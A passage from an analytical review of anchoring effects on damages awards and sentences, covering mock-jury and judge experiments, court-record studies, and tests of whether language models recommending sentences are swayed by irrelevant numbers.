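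The renovation cost had a large effect all the same. The mean award was $80,117 after the lower cost and $350,567 after the higher one, which gives an anchoring index, calculated from means, of

$$AI = \frac{350{,}567 - 80{,}117}{1{,}500{,}000 - 50{,}000} \approx 0.19$$

With the income figures, the means were $78,483 and $552,433, and the index was 0.33. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for a real difference between the two descriptions is weak. The two high-anchor groups differed by about $200,000, with a margin of error of roughly $340,000 either way, estimated from the published spreads. The predicted interaction between an anchor's size and its meaning became significant only after the researchers controlled for other factors, including students' opinions of the plaintiff and the defendant. Students gave those opinions after choosing an award, so the anchor may have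 influenced the opinions too. When the researchers analysed the square roots of the awards, to reduce the influence of a few very high ones, the interaction narrowly missed significance.

The part of the theory about severity has better support. Students who called their own award low had given an average of $20,524, compared with $203,448 for those who called it medium and $606,250 for those who called it high. *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions* reports three further experiments with a total of 1,064 participants. Without any guidance, mock jurors gave more money for severe concussions than for mild ones. When a lawyer explained which sums went with which level of severity, awards in the severe cases varied less. These jurors already had a sense of how bad the injury was and mainly needed help converting it into dollars.

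Rachlinski and colleagues favour a similar explanation of anchoring, which Frederick and Mochon call scale distortion. People who had just estimated the weight of a raccoon gave lower estimates for the weight of a giraffe, but their estimates of its height and of how many grand pianos would balance it did not change. They still thought of the giraffe as equally large, and only their translation of its weight into pounds had shifted. Similarly, a juror could hear a huge demand, think no worse of the injury than before, and still award more money. This explanation fits awards for pain well, but it fits the cancer case less well because the larger demand there also changed what jurors believed about the cause of the illness.

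### Professional judges and a hopeless motion

American judges set damages themselves when a case has no jury. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested whether a legal threshold with almost no bearing on a case could influence them. The sample was 167 federal magistrate judges, according to Keith Lee, a lawyer writing on the legal site Above the Law. They read about a plaintiff whom a delivery truck had badly injured. Half of them only set the damages. The others first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it did not reach $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Nearly all of them correctly rejected the motion.

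The judges who had ruled on the motion then awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the others. The medians quoted in Buck (2008), $882,000 and $1 million, differ by only 12%. Much of the gap between the averages must therefore come from very large awards in the group without the motion. The first group's median is identical to its mean, which may be a copying error. Buck points out that the result gives lawyers a reason to file motions they expect to lose.

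In another experiment by the same researchers, some judges learned during settlement talks that the plaintiff would accept $175,000, and others that the plaintiff would take no less than $10 million. The rules of evidence forbid judges to use such information at trial, but their awards still moved towards the figure they had heard. In a further experiment, administrative law judges set damages for a woman whose supervisor had called her racial epithets and then fired her. All of them read that she had seen a similar case on a court television show. The median award was $6,250 when she named no amount and $50,000 when she said that the woman on the show had received $415,300.

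Rachlinski and colleagues used the television show again with 242 judges in Ohio. The plaintiff had lost his right arm, and he mentioned that "a victim like me" had won $150,000 or $10 million on the show. The materials told the judges that they had ruled the remark irrelevant. Half of the judges also read about real awards in different cases. Among the other half, the median award was $500,000 after the low figure, $750,000 without a figure and $1 million after the high one. The effect of the low figure held up in both of the researchers' main analyses, but the effect of the high figure appeared only when they compared medians, not whole distributions.

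Most of these numbers were at least somewhat informative. A motion to dismiss might show that the defendant honestly considered the claim small, and a settlement offer is certainly informative. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge this about their earlier work. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026) later used a street address as the anchor in a study with 563 judges, and they report in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* that even this influenced the judges' decisions. This is among the clearest evidence since the dice experiment that irrelevant numbers influence legal professionals.

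### Damage caps

Many legislatures cap the damages a plaintiff can recover, usually damages for pain and suffering or punitive damages, which punish the defendant. A cap prevents awards above it, but according to research that Rachlinski and colleagues review, it can also raise awards in small cases, because jurors considering $10,000 learn that the law allows perhaps $500,000. Jurors who face a cap on one kind of damages also tend to award more of another kind. For these reasons some lawyers argue that juries should not hear about caps, but judges can't avoid knowing about them.

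The Supreme Court of Canada has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978 and adjusts the cap for inflation. Rachlinski and colleagues asked 115 Canadian trial judges to set damages in a hypothetical case involving lasting neck pain and headaches. The researchers expected the case to be worth $30,000 to $50,000. Half of the judges also read a reminder of the current cap, which was between $332,236 and $367,160 depending on the year. The median award was $57,500 without the reminder and $85,000 with it. Canadian judges know roughly what the cap is, so the reminder gave them little new information.

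Almost all of the effect came from the year in which the defendant mentioned the cap. The median that year was $45,000 without a reminder of the cap and $100,000 with one. With a reminder, the median rose from $87,500 to $97,500 when the plaintiff mentioned the cap, and from $55,000 to $60,000 when neither side did. Judges may have inferred that a defendant would bring up the limit only if the claim could approach it. But each of the three groups without a reminder had fewer than 20 judges, and their medians ranged from $45,000 to $87,500 for the same injury, so the difference between the parties could partly reflect which judges attended each year.

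The researchers also gave a similar case to 65 newly elected judges in New York, half of whom read that damages were capped at $750,000. The median award was $250,000 among judges who read about the cap and $100,000 among the others. No judge in either group awarded more than $750,000, so the cap did not prevent any higher awards.

The table compares each anchor in these experiments with no anchor, using the logarithmic scale. A value of 0.5 means that the median moved halfway to the anchor in proportional terms.

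| Judges | Number shown | Median without it | Median with it | Logarithmic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal magistrate judges | $75,000 minimum | $1,000,000 | $882,000 | 0.05 |
| Administrative law judges | $415,300 television award | $6,250 | $50,000 | 0.50 |
| Canadian trial judges | Cap of about $340,000 | $57,500 | $85,000 | 0.22 |
| New York trial judges | $750,000 cap | $100,000 | $250,000 | 0.45 |
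| Ohio judges | $150,000 television award | $750,000 | $500,000 | 0.25 |
| Ohio judges | $10 million television award | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.11 |

Every number moved the median towards itself, but the size of the shift varied widely. It was largest in the discrimination case, where the only loss was mental anguish and the judges had no physical injury to go by. This fits the idea that anchors matter most when nothing else suggests a figure, but the cases and the judges differed in too many other ways to prove it.

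### Sentences without a suggested number

Rachlinski and colleagues included two experiments on prison terms in which nobody proposed a sentence. In the first, 135 judges, mostly from American state courts, sentenced a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar. Judges who had to answer in years gave him 9.7 years on average, while those who had to answer in months gave him the equivalent of 5.5 years. Although the unit is not an anchor, it had a larger effect than many anchors do. Some states use months for lesser crimes, so the word could have suggested a mild offence, but the researchers doubt that experienced judges would misread a killing in that way. Comparisons between sentences from judges and language models should use the same unit for both.

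In the other experiment, judges sentenced two unrelated defendants, one for manslaughter and one for a threat or minor assault. Half of them sentenced the manslaughter case first. The first sentence could draw the second closer to it (assimilation), or push it further away by making the second crime seem milder or graver by comparison (contrast).

| Judges | Minor offence, sentenced first | Minor offence, after the manslaughter | Manslaughter, sentenced first | Manslaughter, after the minor offence |
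|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States military | 1.15 years | 1.61 years | 8.52 years | 6.65 years |
| Arizona | 0.56 | 0.82 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| Netherlands (including suspended terms) | 0.14 | 0.76 | 6.46 | 5.79 |

All three groups showed assimilation, giving the minor offender a longer sentence after sentencing the killer. The Dutch judges' sentence rose from less than two months to about nine, though much of the longer term was suspended. The manslaughter sentence changed significantly only among the military judges. The anchor here was each judge's own sentence in an unrelated case.

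### What a mock trial leaves out

The students in the meaningful-anchor experiment read 1,272 words and decided alone, whereas real jurors may listen for days and then have to agree with each other. Combining twelve separate answers by computer cannot show the effect of that discussion. Averaging cancels the differences between jurors, but if all twelve have moved towards the same $5 million demand, their average has too. In a real discussion, one juror might persuade the others to ignore the demand, or the first speaker might repeat it and strengthen its influence. Recorded deliberations suggest that real jurors receive plaintiffs' demands less favourably than mock jurors do.

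Many of the experiments also isolate a single decision. Participants learn that the defendant is liable and that someone has already paid the medical bills, so they only have to set damages for pain. In a real trial, jurors usually decide these matters together, and one decision can affect another. Isolating one decision makes the effect of an anchor easier to measure, but it removes much of the other information that might weaken that effect.

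As in the sentencing experiments, real judges decided hypothetical cases, and Rachlinski and colleagues accept that this may have made the judges less careful. In court, judges can also take time to consult earlier decisions, and they often have to explain their awards. Having to give reasons has reduced anchoring in some experiments, but it did not for the administrative law judges, whose awards still followed the television figure.

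## Records of real courts

Court records cover decisions with real consequences, but prosecutors don't choose their demands at random, as an experimenter can. They usually ask for more in more serious cases, which judges would punish more severely even if the prosecutor named no figure. A correlation between demands and sentences therefore combines the effect of the demand with the effect of the facts of the case.

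In an invented example, three burglars deserve 12, 24 and 36 months. The prosecutor always asks for 50% more, so the demands are 18, 36 and 54 months. The judge ignores the demands and passes the deserved sentences. The recorded sentences rise by two months for every three months demanded and correlate perfectly with the demands, although the demands had no influence on them.

In general, suppose that a sentence $Y$ depends on the demand $D$ and the severity of the case $S$, so that $Y = \beta D + \gamma S$. The pull of the number is $\beta$. A researcher who compares sentences with demands alone will instead find a slope of

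$$b = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

With the three burglars, $\beta$ is 0 and the second term is 2/3, so the whole slope comes from severity.

The usual remedy is to compare cases with the same charge and a similar criminal record, but this controls only for the aspects of severity that were recorded. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, notes that judges also respond to things missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The prosecutor has often noticed the same things before choosing a demand, so cases that look identical in a database can still differ in ways that affect both the demand and the sentence.

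### Recommendations in Chinese courts

Lin and colleagues analysed 520 sentences from Chinese courts, where the procuratorate, the public prosecution service, recommends a punishment. The recommendation markedly influenced prison terms, fines and the length of probation. They regard this as an anchoring effect and a form of cognitive bias.

Comparing recommendations with sentences isn't enough to support that conclusion. The procuratorate and the court consider the same crime under the same law, so they should often choose similar punishments independently. Agreement on all three kinds of punishment adds little support, because a more serious crime can lead both to choose a longer term and a larger fine. A court may also follow a recommendation because the law gives it weight.

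Sentences tended to follow the recommendation less closely when the court changed the conviction, when the circumstances relevant to sentencing changed at trial, or when the defendant had a lawyer. A judge who used the recommendation purely as evidence would also follow it less closely in the first two situations, since a figure meant for robbery is weak evidence of the right sentence for theft. The agreement that remains in those cases would be a better test of anchoring, because the recommendation and the sentence are no longer based on the same facts.

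A defence lawyer could weaken the relationship by proposing a lower sentence, as in the experiment with German law students, or by bringing up mitigating facts. Defendants with lawyers may also face different charges from those without. The study therefore shows that Chinese sentences are closely related to the procuratorate's recommendations, but not how much shorter a given sentence would have been if the procuratorate had asked for less.

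### Errors in guideline worksheets

To separate a number's effect on a sentence from the effect of the facts, researchers need cases in which the number changed for a reason unrelated to the crime. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) uses arithmetic mistakes in the US state of Maryland, where judges receive a worksheet that converts details of the offence and the defendant's record into an advisory recommendation for the sentence. About one in ten of the worksheets contained such a mistake.

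Two hypothetical defendants sold the same quantity of the same drug and have identical records. The correct recommendation for both is 24 months, but an arithmetic error on the second defendant's worksheet raises his to 36. No prosecutor or sentencing commission decided that he deserved more. If judges give defendants like him six months more on average, the number has a pull of 6/12, or 0.5. The calculation is the same as for the anchoring index, except that the second anchor comes from a clerical error.

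The 2011 working paper that preceded the article gives results for each type of crime. In drug cases, the direct effect of the recommendation was about half as large as the overall correlation between recommendations and sentences. The other half presumably reflected facts and preferences that judges shared with the people who wrote the guidelines. In violent cases, recommendations that were too high had the same reduced effect, but judges responded more strongly to recommendations that were too low. In property cases, there was no evidence that the recommendation itself affected sentences.

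The drug result suggests how much a raw correlation can overstate the effect of a recommended number. If each extra month in the recommendation goes with 0.8 extra months in the sentence, for example, only about 0.4 months would be due to the number. The overstatement in China may not be the same size, but there is probably some.

The method works only if the mistakes are accidental. If errors are more common in complicated cases, and complicated cases also receive unusual sentences, the comparison again can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the facts. A lawyer who fills in a worksheet might also make a mistake on purpose to help their side. Judges who notice an error will probably disregard the number, so the estimates may understate how strongly judges follow a number they believe.

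Even a clean result would not show that the judges behaved irrationally, because they had good reason to believe that the worksheet was right, whereas the German lawyers who rolled dice had no reason to trust their total. The effect on a defendant with a wrong worksheet is much the same whether or not the judge's trust in it was reasonable.

The results for violent crime resemble those of the manslaughter experiment in Germany, where a low request from the defence moved sentences at least as much as a high demand did. The results for property crime are harder to reconcile with the experiments. Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges see so many property cases that they don't need the worksheet, but the German experiments found no evidence that experience protects against anchoring. Both could be right, since those experiments compared people with more and less legal experience, and familiarity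 with one kind of crime may matter more. But thieves and drug dealers differ in many ways besides how familiar judges are with their crimes, and there may have been an effect for property crime that the study didn't detect.

Official numbers don't always have much influence. Many American courts have risk assessment tools, which use a person's age, charges and record to estimate how likely that person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on real decisions about pretrial release and sentencing, and that judges often override them. Their review was not exhaustive and relied mainly on American studies. One possible reason for the difference is that a risk score isn't a proposed sentence, so a judge who accepts that a defendant is dangerous still has to decide on a number of months. Laboratory anchors also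 have less effect when they refer to a different quantity from the one being judged.

### Demands that jurors call outrageous

Civil juries normally deliberate in private, so records show the plaintiff's demand and the award but not how jurors got from one to the other. *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (Diamond, Murphy and colleagues, 2011) examines the deliberations in 31 cases, with 33 plaintiffs, in which the jury awarded damages. It describes how jurors responded to plaintiffs' requests and to figures that the defence conceded.

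Jurors were much more critical of plaintiffs' demands than the mock-jury experiments suggest. They often dismissed the overall demand as irrelevant or outrageous, and their verdicts reflected this. Requests for pain and suffering drew more hostile reactions and influenced awards less than requests based on more objective evidence did. Diamond and colleagues conclude that extreme demands, including those with no numerical basis in the trial evidence, may have little undue influence.

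The comparison between types of damages has the same problem as the comparison between demands and sentences. If a plaintiff's payslips show that she lost $40,000 in wages, her lawyer will ask for $40,000 and the jury may well award it, but the jury could have reached that figure from the payslips alone. A close match between request and award is therefore weak evidence of anchoring where objective records exist. Unsurprisingly, the match is closer for wages than for pain.

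The weaker relationship for pain and suffering is more informative. Lawyers presumably ask for more when an injury is worse, so requests and awards should rise together even without anchoring. The weak relationship therefore suggests that the requests themselves did not influence jurors much.

But a juror can reject a number and still be influenced by it. Suppose that a jury would have awarded $200,000 without a request, hears a demand for $5 million, calls it ridiculous and awards $300,000. The award is only 6% of the demand, yet the plaintiff has gained $100,000. On the logarithmic scale, the index is

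$$AI_{\log} = \frac{\ln 300{,}000 - \ln 200{,}000}{\ln 5{,}000{,}000 - \ln 200{,}000} = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 25} \approx 0.13$$

This is about the size of the shift that the $10 million television award produced among judges in Ohio. Researchers can't measure such a shift in real deliberations, because no second jury decides the same case without hearing the demand. Jurors' statements about a number don't settle whether it influenced them either, because most of the lawyers who rolled dice also called their number irrelevant.

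The sample is also small. With 33 plaintiffs, an observed correlation of 0.4 between requests and awards would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.07 to 0.65. The study covers only cases that ended in an award, so it leaves out any cases in which an outrageous demand caused the jury to reject the claim altogether.

Mock jurors in one experiment also awarded less after a request they considered excessive, so the laboratory results are less uniform than they look when contrasted with real juries. The demands may differ too, because real lawyers can adjust theirs to what a jury might accept, while an experimenter can choose an absurd one.

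### Sentences passed after a murder case

A judge's own earlier decision can also serve as a reference point. A judge who has just sent a murderer to prison for 40 years might give the next robber a longer sentence (assimilation) or a shorter one (contrast). In the working paper *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) used felony records from Cook County, which includes Chicago, to find out which happens. The data cover 117,915 sentencing decisions by 56 judges between March 2011 and December 2022.

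First-degree murder carries 20 to 60 years in prison in Illinois, and sometimes life. Srinivasan selected murder sentences by judges who had not sentenced another first-degree murderer in the previous 100 days, and took each judge's other sentences from the 100 days before and after. The comparison group was judges in the same courthouse who sentenced no first-degree murderer in that period. He predicted each sentence from the charge, the judge, the time and place, and the defendant's race, sex and age, then compared how far actual sentences departed from the predictions. This difference-in-differences design removes any change that affected all the judges in a courthouse at once. He left out the murderers' other charges and their co-defendants.

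Before the murder sentence, the two groups' sentences differed by less than five days on average. In the ten days after it, the judges who had sentenced a murderer gave other defendants 97 days more, or 13% of the average sentence of 756 days. Over the following 90 days, the difference averaged 37 days. About 6% of defendants are sentenced within ten days of a murder sentence by the same judge, so the effect reaches more than a few people.

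The 97-day increase could come from more defendants going to prison rather than from longer prison terms. Srinivasan counts probation and other sentences without prison as zero days, and these make up 44% of the total, so the average for those who do go to prison is about 1,350 days. If judges sent seven more defendants in every hundred to prison for that long, the overall average would rise by about 97 days without any change to existing prison terms.

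Cook County assigns many cases to judges at random, so the two groups of judges are less likely to have had different kinds of cases. But judges could postpone their more serious cases until a murder case is over, and the share of serious felonies rose by about two percentage points in the ten days afterwards. Srinivasan controls for the class of felony, and hearings are usually scheduled weeks or months ahead by agreement with both sides, but he accepts that differences within a class could bias the result. His margins of error are also probably too narrow, because they treat each sentence as independent even though all the sentences a judge gives in the same ten days follow the same murder case.

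The effect was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer than for others. It was 131 days larger for Black defendants than for non-Black ones, which nearly doubled the existing sentencing gap between the two groups. If the effect came only from a number staying in the judge's mind, it should not depend on the next defendant's race. Srinivasan suggests that judges punish people who remind them of the murderer. He calls the result "anchoring-like" because hearing a murder case also involves violent evidence and could leave a judge angry or more worried about crime.

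He also found that the effect was 211 days larger for serious felonies than for lesser ones, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.053). The difference fits the idea of resemblance, but it could also arise because the sentencing ranges for serious felonies are wider, or because a uniform 13% increase adds more days to a long sentence than to a short one.

If the preceding sentence is the anchor, its effect is very weak by laboratory standards. Even the 20-year minimum for murder is about 6,500 days above the average sentence, so a shift of 97 days corresponds to an anchoring index of about 0.015. Percentage increases are easier to compare with the experiments in which American judges sentenced a minor offender either first or straight after a killer. Sentencing the killer first increased the minor offender's sentence by 40% among military judges and 46% among Arizona judges,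 roughly three times the increase among Cook County judges, who could have had several days and other cases between the two decisions.

Other evidence favours contrast. Srinivasan notes that his result is the opposite of what Pepitone and DiNubile found in a 1976 laboratory experiment, which he considers the closest match to his setting. His result also differs from a 2016 study of asylum judges by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, in which judges tended to reverse direction from one case to the next, as if a run of similar decisions had to end. But asylum judges only grant or deny claims, so one decision provides no number that could anchor the next.

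## Experiments in which language models recommend sentences

The most direct test of whether an irrelevant number changes the sentence an AI model recommends used one model and one shoplifting case, and the effect was small. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of prosecutors' and defence lawyers' demands, although a real case file is more likely to contain a demand than the result of a dice throw.

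### A shoplifting case and eleven dice totals

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. A decision model returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, so other software can act on its output directly.

The researchers adapted the German experiment in which lawyers threw loaded dice. The prompt opened with the sum of two dice, followed by the same shoplifting case each time. Jev then rated the appropriate sentence on an ordered scale from 3 to 9 months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each possible sum from 2 to 12.

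Jev numbers the levels of a scale from 0 to $n-1$ and gives each level $i$ a probability $p_i$. It returns a score $S$, the average level weighted by these probabilities. If the levels are evenly spaced between 3 and 9 months, the implied sentence $M$ is

$$S = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} i\,p_i, \qquad M = 3 + \frac{6}{n-1}\,S$$

Imperatrice and colleagues do not state how many levels they used. With one level per month, there would be seven levels, and the implied sentence would be 3 + S months, where S is the score. Suppose Jev gave a probability of 5% to three months, 10% to four, 15% to five, 25% to six, 20% to seven, 15% to eight and 10% to nine. The score would be 3.3 and the implied sentence would be 6.3 months, although the most probable answer would be six.

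| Sum of the dice | Mean implied sentence (months) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.338 |
| 3 | 6.248 |
| 9 | 6.550 |
| 12 | 6.811 |

The implied sentence was 0.302 months (about nine days) longer after a 9 than after a 3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.287 to 0.318 months. That gives an anchoring index of 0.05, compared with 0.42 for the German lawyers. The difference between sums of 2 and 12 was 0.473 months, or about two weeks.

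The sentence fell between dice sums of 2 and 4 and generally rose from 5 onwards. If Jev's answers simply moved towards the number, the shortest sentence should have followed a 2, but that sentence was longer than the one after a 3. Comparing 9 with 2 instead of 3 would have given a difference of only 0.212 months. The test had no version without dice, so the results don't show whether high numbers lengthened the sentence, low numbers shortened it, or both.

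Jev returned very low confidence in these answers. Its confidence value is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{unif}}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the average distance from the most probable level and $D_{\text{unif}}$ is the average distance from the middle of the scale when all levels are equally likely. In the invented example above, $D$ is 1.3 levels and $D_{\text{unif}}$ is 1.71, so the confidence is 24%. In the experiment, mean confidence peaked at 17.6% after a 7 and fell to 0.8% after a 12. Software that ignored answers below 20% confidence would probably have ignored most of these.

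### How far the dice result reaches

The confidence intervals are narrow because Jev responds almost identically each time it gets the same prompt. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) ran Jev seven times on 572 CVs and found that its scores typically varied by half a point on a 100-point scale. The sentencing test's published margins of error likewise imply that responses to the same dice sum had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 months.

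Most of the 5,500 responses therefore add little information, and the experiment amounts to eleven slightly different prompts about one case. The small spread also inflates Cohen's d to about 4, five times the value that psychologists usually call large.

The scale also limits the result, because Jev could only choose between three and nine months, a much narrower range than German judges used for the original shoplifting file. The range may itself have acted as an anchor, since it implies that a reasonable sentence lies inside it. All the means in the table are close to the midpoint of six months, which is also where the mean would fall for a model with no preference.

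How much a nine-day shift matters may depend on how software uses the score. TypeSafe's documentation warns against reading exact values between the levels. A program that rounded to whole months would turn 6.248 into six and 6.550 into seven, so the defendant would serve an extra month because of the dice.

Jev's prompt also gave less reason to consider the number than the lawyers had, because it did not present the total as a prosecutor's demand or ask a comparative question. This difference in procedure could explain part of the gap between the two indices.

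The German experiment may also have been in Jev's training data, which could have affected its answers. In another part of the study, Jev answered a famous probability problem correctly in all 500 responses but a rewritten version wrongly in all 500. The researchers used original and rewritten versions for their other tests of classic biases, but not for anchoring. If Jev learned in training to recognize a dice roll before sentencing as a trap, the anchoring result understates how much irrelevant numbers affect it elsewhere, but if it learned to reproduce the published finding, the result overstates the effect.

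### Chat models without a demand

No published experiment in English, German or Chinese appears to have given a chat model the same criminal case with different demands from the prosecution or the defence. Several studies have tested other influences on models in legal roles.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) covers the halo effect, in which one good quality makes people judge a person more favorably overall, and the virtuous victim effect, in which people see someone as more moral for having been wronged. The study used altered case descriptions so that chat models could not rely on their memory of published ones, a check that the Jev dice test lacked.

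In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors with different backgrounds reacted to emotional statements from defendants. The jurors' early impressions tended to persist, and a statement could help or harm the defendant. This persistence resembles anchoring, but it doesn't show whether an initial number would have a similar effect on a model.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, as it is meant to, so the result is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o would follow a sentencing demand more closely than it should.

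Other studies compare models' sentences with those of human judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced two fictional defendants, one for rape and one for violence. The models' sentences varied less than those of 123 retired judges and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences. The paper describes this as a sign of accuracy but notes that nobody knows the correct sentence.

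Low variation doesn't protect a model from anchoring. Suppose four judges choose 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. Their average is 5, and they differ from it by 2 years on average. A model that always recommends 6.5 years is 1.5 years from the average, so it looks more accurate than the judges. But if the model reached 6.5 because of a high number in the file, it would recommend the same excess for every defendant with that file. Judges who differ in how they respond to the number would not all make the same mistake.

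*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) reports a strong correlation between models' predictions and sentences from real courts. The correlation is useful to lawyers who want to predict an outcome. But if a case file contains the prosecutor's sentencing demand, a model could match the court partly by repeating it. To learn how well a model judges the facts, researchers have to remove the demand from the file.

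### What prison-term datasets contain

The same problem could affect prison-term prediction, a common test in which a model reads the facts of a decided case and predicts the sentence. Much of this work uses CAIL2018, a collection of Chinese criminal cases from an official website.

LawBench, a set of Chinese-language legal tests for language models, includes 500 of these cases. According to *Agents on the Bench* (Jiang and Yang, 2024), each prompt contains the facts, the charge and the full text of the relevant statute. The statute often gives a range, such as 3 to 10 years for less serious intentional homicide. These numbers could anchor the model's answer, but they are legal limits that a judge has to consider.

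Jiang and Yang used the cases to simulate a panel of one professional and two lay judges, all played by language models. Each model first proposes a sentence alone, then can revise it after the panel discusses the case. A model that moves towards a colleague's sentence could be anchoring on the number or responding to the colleague's argument. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to keep the argument the same and change only the number.

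In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used 82,138 cases from the CAIL2018 collection and 1,698 from CJO22. Their models receive only a description of the facts. One description printed in the paper covers a fraud of 50,000 yuan, the arrest, the confession and the compensation paid to the victim, but does not include a recommended sentence.

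Some of the other descriptions may still mention the prosecutor's recommendation. Chen and colleagues list filters that remove, for example, cases with several charges and cases that ended without a prison term, but none that removes passages about the recommendation. CJO22 especially needs checking because its descriptions average 1,170 words, compared with 316 in CAIL2018. A simple first check would be to search both collections for 量刑建议, the Chinese term for a sentencing recommendation.

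The models' results suggest that few case descriptions reveal the sentence the court imposed. The largest model that Chen and colleagues tested without extra training or retrieved documents chose the correct one of ten sentence ranges in 38% of CAIL2018 cases and 37% of CJO22 cases. If most descriptions included a recommended sentence that the court then followed, a model could do much better by copying it.

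Lin and Li explain in *Bindingness or Determinacy* that, under China's 2018 Criminal Procedure Law, courts should generally adopt the procuratorate's recommended sentence when the defendant has admitted guilt and accepted punishment. A model that moved to the recommended term in such a case would be following this rule, which need not involve anchoring.

In *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, an article on standardised sentencing in the age of AI, Wang (王, 2025) writes that AI-assisted sentencing is already an important part of China's digital justice programme, but warns that tools meant to assist judges could come to dominate their decisions. It is unclear whether any court gives such a tool the procuratorate's recommended term. A court that wants a second opinion on the recommendation would do better to withhold it, because a model given the number may simply repeat it. A tool that drafts the final judgment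 would need the recommendation, because the judgment has to address it.

### A lean towards prosecution without a number

A model may favour the prosecution even when nobody suggests a sentence. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) studied an earlier decision, whether to file charges. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for more than 140,000 legal memos based on 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offences. The model recommended prosecution in nearly every situation they tested. The suspect's race made almost no difference, although the researchers had expected to find racial bias.

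Each memo came with a score from 0 to 100, and any score above 50 favoured filing charges. The user was either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and the instructions were either short or detailed. The researchers also wrote a flawed version of each report. Some flaws were minor inconsistencies, but eight reports had a severe flaw, such as facts that ruled out part of the offence or a serious breach of the constitution by the police.

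The table gives approximate average scores, calculated from the coefficients that Pulvino and colleagues published.

| User and instructions | Original report | Report with a severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer, detailed | 74 | 39 |
| Prosecutor, detailed | 80 | 49 |
| Defence lawyer, short | 85 | 70 |
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 60 |

The scores for the original reports are weak evidence of bias. All 20 reports describe real arrests, and many may have justified charges. Without human prosecutors' decisions on the same reports, nobody can say whether 80 is too high. The high scores from the defence prompts are also less surprising than they look, because these prompts asked what the defence should expect the prosecutor to do, and an accurate prediction would be the same whichever side asked for it.

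The flawed reports are better evidence. With short instructions, the average score still favoured charges when the report had a severe flaw. With detailed instructions, a severe flaw brought the average below 50, but smaller flaws lowered it by only about four to six points. The detailed instructions also told the model to consider diversion programmes and limited resources, and used a different scoring scale, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the amount of detail alone.

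GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, and Pulvino and colleagues accept that newer models probably reason better about law. Their study also involved no sentence lengths or numeric demands, so it doesn't measure anchoring. But it shows why a test of how demands affect sentences needs a version with no demand. If a model recommends 30 months after a prosecutor asks for 36, the demand may have raised the sentence, or the model might have recommended 30 months without it.

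### An experiment on the parties' demands

Imhoff and Nickolaus's study of German law students is a good template because it varied both sides' demands and the order in which they appeared. A similar experiment on chat models could use 30 cases covering several offences, newly written so that they could not have been in any model's training data. Each case would appear in nine versions with identical facts and arguments.

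| Versions of each case | What they would measure |
|---|---|
| No demand | The sentence the model recommends on the facts alone |
| Low or high demand from the prosecutor | The pull of the prosecution's number |
| Low or high demand from the defence | Whether the defence's number has a similar pull |
| The prosecutor's two numbers, described as random | The pull of a number that carries no information |
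| High prosecution and low defence demands, in both orders | Whether the first or the last number counts for more |

The researchers would first run the version without a demand, then set the demands at, say, 50% below and above the model's median sentence for that case. The model could give a sentence of any length in months, and the researchers would count acquittals and suspended sentences separately. The main test would leave out the comparative question.

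Repeated runs matter more for chat models than for Jev. In Ul Haq and colleagues' study of CVs, scores from GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, varied about eight times as much between identical runs as Jev's did. Twenty runs of each version would produce 5,400 responses per model, slightly fewer than Imperatrice and colleagues collected for their single case.

The researchers would calculate an anchoring index for each case and average the 30 values. If the index had a standard deviation of 0.2 across cases, the average would have a margin of error of about ±0.07. That would be precise enough to detect an anchoring effect as strong as the German lawyers', but detecting one as weak as Jev's would take several times as many cases.

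A further version could use the severe flaws from Pulvino and colleagues. If the file shows that the prosecutor's main evidence is inadmissible, a model that treats the prosecutor's demand as evidence should follow it less closely, whereas a merely anchored model would move towards it as much as before.

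## Experiments in which language models recommend damages, prices and budgets

None of the experiments below tested how changing the sum a plaintiff claimed, an earlier award or last year's budget affects a model's recommendation. Conclusions about damages and public budgets therefore rest on related tasks. These are simulated civil trials, refund requests, grading, retail pricing and a marketing budget that Malberg and colleagues combined with a random 87%. In most of them, the model makes a judgment with someone else's answer already in the prompt.

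### A stronger plaintiff in a simulated trial

In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated Chinese civil trials using complaints, defences and evidence from real cases. One language model played the judge and another played both parties. The models examined the evidence, debated and made closing statements before the judge wrote a judgment. After the main stages, a model summarised the hearing and kept the important figures, so a claimed sum could reach the judge several times.

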